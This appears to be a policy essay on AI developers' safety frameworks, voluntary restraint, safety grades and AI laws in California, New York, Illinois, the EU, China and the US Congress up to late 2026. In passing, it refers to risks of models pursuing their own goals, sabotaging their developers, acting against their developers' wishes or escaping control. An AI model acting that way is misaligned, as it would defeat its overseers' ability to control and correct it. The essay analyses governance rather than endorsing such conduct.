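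Anthropic rewrote its policy at an awkward time. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the company replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the new model, although the old threshold hadn't yet required one. Its explanation for the rewrite also has some merit, because a company that must stop when it reaches a threshold has a strong motive to decide that it hasn't reached it.

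Anthropic (2026) also described a failed attempt at persuasion when it announced the new version. It had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would convince other companies and governments to act, which is close to the original proposal. But the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. A company that can't tell whether its own model is dangerous, despite knowing it best, will struggle to convince a reluctant rival.

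Cost seems to have mattered as much as doubt. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced the ASL-3 protections on its own and at reasonable cost, and it has kept them. It no longer promises the later safeguards, which might be impossible without help from governments and other companies.

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the update as bringing a sharper focus and stronger requirements, and the update did add a new kind of report on whether safeguards work. But Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate precautions, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Part of this is a change of wording, since the old limit applied to the risk that remained after precautions. OpenAI also stopped testing for the dangers of persuasion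 and manipulation under the framework, and addressed them through its terms of service instead.

The more important change allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could do this only if it didn't raise the overall level of risk. That condition may not restrain OpenAI much, because once one company has released a dangerous model, each later company can argue that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger.

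Google DeepMind expanded its framework to cover manipulation, models with goals of their own and models in internal use, but according to the Future of Life Institute the framework no longer contains an effective commitment to pause. Meta also backed away from its pause commitment. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that "would" had become "may" throughout. The later version also dropped a commitment to outside tests of the company's safeguards.

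One of the Institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic for undermining safety frameworks "across the board", but the dates suggest that other companies share the blame. Anthropic's footnote came in 2024, OpenAI's clause in 2025 and Anthropic's rewrite in 2026. Each company made its restraint depend on that of the others, so they can abandon their promises one after another without changing their minds about the danger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

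### Restraint that cost something

Companies can act cautiously even when their promises are weaker, and in 2026 two companies held back when their written policies may not have required it. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the general public because it was so good at hacking. The model had found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser, and could write working attacks for as little as $50 each. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first.

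The danger was real, though perhaps smaller than the publicity suggested. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction, because version 3.0 had removed the references to cyber operations two months earlier. A company's framework can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour, even when the company does more than the framework requires.

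Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up. The restriction on models of this class also lasted only about two months. In June the company put a similar model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the release on national security grounds, so officials evidently judged the danger differently than the company did. A company also doesn't have to fear a global catastrophe to hold back a tool that criminals could soon use against its customers.

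In August, OpenAI temporarily slowed the growth of its training, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident that Amodei later cited and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicted that customers would wait longer for new products as a result.

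OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted only two weeks, and the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Still, it paused before the September call and without waiting for its rivals to agree, which a company in a pure prisoner's dilemma would not do. It behaved more like the leading firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the risk is high. Altman had accepted the risk for more than a decade, so an accident and a worrying test result explain the timing of the pause better than acceptance alone.

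Anthropic also forfeited a Pentagon contract in 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model. It objected to uses in autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, but kept other military work that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised. The episode shows that the company will give up revenue for a principle, but is weaker evidence of what the company would give up to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

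In the autumn, two companies gave outsiders something no framework had offered a year earlier. One was Anthropic, which announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish.

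OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Having more evaluators adds more kinds of expertise and reduces dependence on one group's judgment. But each works only within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. If a report concerns a model about to go on sale, a delay of a few weeks could matter more than a redaction.

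The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's power. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't make the examiner leave. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and they have no power to stop a release. An evaluator that offends its host may also get less access next time, which is a good reason to want such arrangements written into law.

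Embedded evaluators still have some power if they can publish their findings. A company can hope that nobody hears about a warning from its own staff, but if it ignores a published warning from METR, it has to explain itself to customers, legislators and perhaps a court. Embedded evaluators also make it easier for rivals to trust each other. METR now works inside both companies, and if it reports that they are keeping their promises, each has better evidence about the other than any public statement could provide. Under its policy, Anthropic needs that kind of evidence before it will delay a release to match its competitors.

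### Whether worried leaders run safer companies

The Future of Life Institute gave its evidence to seven outside experts, who graded the nine companies in six areas. Here are the overall results and three of the areas:

| Company | Overall (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
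| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The four companies whose leaders have publicly voiced fear of extinction from AI average 1.90, and the other five average 0.77, so belief seems at first glance to matter a great deal. The four are the top three companies, whose heads all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Elon Musk's company. Mistral, whose leaders consistently play down such risks, is in last place.

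But the index partly measures belief. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The Institute campaigns on these issues, and its reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked. The grades for risk assessment are a fairer test because they concern what companies do to their models before release. The same three companies lead in those grades, with Meta next, so the inclusion of belief in the scoring can't explain the whole pattern.

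xAI is the clearest exception. Musk has been warning about AI for over a decade, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, and its grade fell from D to F in about half a year. Meta moved the other way, from sixth place to fourth, though LeCun, its chief AI scientist until recently, was a prominent doubter. A leader's fear is evidently not enough to make a company careful, and a company can improve without it.

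Money and staff could explain part of the ranking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford large safety teams, and they also have the most powerful models, which need the most testing. In the White House study, the six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers that helps its members meet such commitments. But resources can't be the whole explanation, since Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, scored 13%. Meta could also have afforded to match Anthropic.

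Customers seem to matter most for security. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Amazon scored 74% on protecting its models from theft, by far the best result, while Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%. Amazon's leaders have said little about extinction, but the company rents computers to banks and governments, which won't trust their data to a host with poor security. Meta, which had released the weights of many of its models, scored 10%. A business that sells security can apply its existing engineers and paperwork to AI, whatever its chief executive thinks of the long-term risks.

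Two of Google DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Legg, have long accepted the risk, but the company's framework scored only 12% on governance, meaning who decides, who checks and who can object. G42, an Abu Dhabi company much less prominent in debates about extinction, scored 38%. It promised annual outside audits and has a committee to oversee the risks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies away from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious rules because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, the strictest promises would come from the companies whose promises matter least.

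Accepting the risk probably most affects what kind of company people found and what kind of staff it attracts. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and they hired people who shared their concern. Those people built the tests and safeguards, and would have been hard to keep if the company had abandoned that work. This would explain why the companies with worried founders do more safety research and testing. It would also explain why accepting the risk made so little difference to promises to pause, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weakened, as did Meta. Testing gives safety staff work to do at relatively little expense to the company, whereas a pause would set back everyone who works there.

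The law is another possible explanation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all updated their frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the rules in California and the EU. Legal duties can also lead companies to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to replace "will" with "may". Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, so being based where the law is strict doesn't guarantee good conduct. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no published frameworks, still scored above xAI, and the reviewers attributed their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

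## Whether AI safety laws waited for developers to agree

By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all had binding rules for advanced AI, even though several of the companies covered had fought them. The heads of the leading companies were publicly asking for a comparable US federal law, but Congress had not passed one. This pattern would be unlikely if laws had to wait for developers to agree.

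### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

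OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules, and that a state law could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. For example, Wiener dropped a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue over poor precautions before they had done any harm. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it wasn't certain. Musk said California should probably pass the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also supported it, including some whose employers were lobbying against it.

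Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, though he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. A small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, he wrote, while a large one would face strict standards even for trivial uses. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he was considering their business too.

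Exactly a year later he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
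| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their precautions and follow them, but it doesn't specify how good the precautions must be. An earlier version included audits, but Wiener removed them shortly before the final vote.

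Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI never took as clear a position, but it had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed. Trade groups and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained critical.

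Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Anthropic had leaned towards it, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 probably wasn't the main reason that bill became law. The bill had changed much more than the companies' positions had. After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group of experts. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The report recommended making companies disclose more, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. Anthropic said the new law would formalise what it and several rivals already did. The law still has some value, because a company that has been publishing its safety tests voluntarily can no longer quietly stop.

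### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or rewrite the bill. In November, the political fund Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, out of Congress. The fund's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to align most of it with SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.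 New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), developers had to register with the state from November 2026.

Illinois then passed SB 315, which requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, a requirement California had taken out. The bill passed with broad support, as Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, described it as modelled on the California and New York laws, and quoted Pritzker's complaint that many in Washington were "captive to special interests".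 California's weak law therefore didn't prevent Illinois from passing a stronger one, and it gave Illinois a text to start from.

### The European Union

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, in 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the one behind ChatGPT. The European Parliament pressed for such rules after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had already lobbied to keep its models out of the law's "high-risk" category, and in May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, briefly threatened to pull the company out of Europe if it couldn't comply. That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules with self-regulation, which suited Mistral, the leading French developer. Parliament refused, and the two sides agreed on a compromise in December.

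Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how they built the model. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion, which is six thousand times the maximum for one violation in California.

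The law leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts, including Bengio, drafted the code after consulting about a thousand participants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The objection has some merit, because the act's duties are so general that any useful code has to add detail. But Meta still has to comply with the act. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the code, while those that don't have to show it another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

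In early July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking for a two-year delay to the act. The Commission refused, and within weeks Mistral had signed the code. Signing was the easier way to comply once the law was certain to apply, and it is unlikely that anyone at Mistral had become more worried about catastrophe that month.

### China

Chinese regulators also acted before developers had agreed to anything. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is impossible for models trained on the internet. After companies and academics commented, the final rules required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data. They also exempted systems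 that companies don't offer to the public.

A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service before launch. A technical standard from 2024 sets out how to test the chatbot. For instance, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. More than 600 services had registered by late 2025.

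China's 2023 rules are stronger than California's in one respect, because officials can keep a product off the market. But they mostly cover political content, discrimination and privacy, so they are poor evidence on whether a government can impose rules against a global catastrophe. They also exempt systems that stay inside a company, which might include the most dangerous models. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). These standards are still only planned, but if the whole life cycle includes training and internal use, they would cover what the 2023 rules left out.

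### The US Congress

In 2025 much of the AI industry supported a proposal to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Congress didn't pass a national safety law either.

The company heads' call for a slowdown in September 2026 met what PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) called "political intransigence in Washington". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, counted eleven AI bills that had cleared committee in the House of Representatives but not reached the floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these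 proposals. Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. A White House body called the SI Force has since given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

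By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals before it, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require testing of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
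| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three new proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from July, when the first version of the FRONTIER Act offered uniform national standards to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version had Republican sponsors, while the new proposals have only one Republican backer among them, for the SAFE AI Act.

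The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coolly, and President Trump could veto a bill. The SAFE AI Act would give the government emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, so even if it became law on the new Congress's first day, they wouldn't apply until July 2028.

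### Amodei's plan

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the plan would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block a model's training or release. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

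Amodei's main argument for a law is that nothing else binds everyone, and Anthropic's own conduct illustrates this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would try out a 14-day wait of its own before using a new frontier model for such research, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial given that American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. He is evidently willing to accept a longer wait if his rivals have to accept it too, as the race models would predict.

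Other company heads made related requests within hours. Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said that Amodei's plan was an obvious case. He argued that assessments and auditors are fixed costs, which a very large company with a single family of models can absorb. Many smaller firms build custom models for business customers, and he said they could not afford these costs for each model. In September Sacks had also called the fear of AI a panic and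 said that safety was up to developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He suggested that Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

His point about fixed costs is sound. A $10 million audit would take a sixth of Halden's yearly revenue and a trivial share of Google's. Legislators can exempt small companies, and they often have. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so Halden would be exempt from them. But a law that fully exempts small developers can't cover every dangerous model. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and strip of their safeguards. Newsom had the same worry when he vetoed SB 1047.

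People who want strict rules also warn of regulatory capture, but they fear that AI companies will write rules that are too light for themselves, whereas Sacks fears rules that are too heavy for everyone else. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

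A leaked document supports the second charge better than the first. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

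Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its "safety first" approach*, pointed out that under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have needed a court order to block a model, and the court would have owed no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have had to consider the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of releasing it. Evaluators could have certified themselves. The bill would also have overridden the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Hashim thought the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was.

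Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's wish for protection from a capricious government. Anthropic had reason to want that after the lost Pentagon contract and the order to suspend Claude Fable 5. The draft doesn't look like an attempt to crush small rivals, since cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would hardly have driven start-ups out of business. Hashim also praised its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

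Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz quoted this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and answered that offering such a draft as a starting point was itself a bad sign. Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

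OpenAI has drawn similar criticism. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the framework that OpenAI proposed in June, observes that OpenAI specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure the risks. So a developer can sincerely accept the danger and ask for a law, but still propose a weak one.

### How much the developers' positions mattered

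The EU AI Act is the best example of a strong rule that passed without developers' agreement. No leading developer campaigned for its duties on general-purpose models, and several lobbied to weaken them. But European legislators also cared about consumer safety, copyright and fundamental rights, so the law didn't depend on anyone's fear of extinction. Most of the companies it would affect were American, and the governments that resisted most were those with promising developers of their own, above all France. In California, where the companies are based, the governor vetoed a bill with comparable ambitions. This suggests that developers' opposition has the most influence where a law could restrain them most, though two cases are weak evidence.

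Opposition could be effective without being unanimous. SB 1047 failed even though Musk supported it and Anthropic leaned toward supporting it. Support from one or two companies probably helped SB 53, because Newsom could say that he was regulating the industry without fighting it. But by then the bill had little left in it for the other companies to oppose.

The laws that passed were usually weaker because companies objected. California dropped the audits and the ban on dangerous releases, New York dropped the ban and most of the fines, and China dropped its strictest data requirements. Some of these changes were improvements, since a rule that nobody can obey doesn't make anyone safer. Not all of the losses have been permanent, as the Illinois audits show.

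Proposals in Washington grew stronger between July and December 2026. A change of mind among developers can explain only part of this, because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had accepted the risk for years. AI agents had also caused several alarming incidents over the summer, and voters had shown in November that they were unhappy about AI. The company heads' appeals had still produced no new federal law after eleven weeks, which is a short time for a legislature, but developers' reluctance was no longer the main obstacle.

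The government doesn't always need a new law, either. The Commerce Department had neither the company's agreement nor a new statute from Congress when it ordered Anthropic to suspend the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Although its advisers call the fear of AI a panic, the administration has gone further than any state in controlling releases.

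### Companies that objected

Companies that fought these laws have mostly complied on paper by updating their safety frameworks. This was not difficult, because SB 53 lets a company choose its own commitments.

It is harder to tell whether developers keep their promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable of cyberattacks, and its framework appeared to require extra safeguards in case such a model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Such ambiguity favours the company under SB 53, because the company writes the promise and is the first to interpret it.

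A company can also respond to a law by withholding products where the law applies. Meta kept some of its models out of Europe in 2024 and 2025, blaming unpredictable regulation. This spared European users any danger from using those models, but it didn't protect people elsewhere, and a catastrophe that began elsewhere could still reach Europe.

Mistral hasn't published a framework, but that doesn't necessarily violate the European code. The code requires a framework only for models with systemic risk, and companies send it to the EU's AI Office, publishing a summary only where this would help reduce the risk. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about how the reluctant companies are behaving, but the public can't check.
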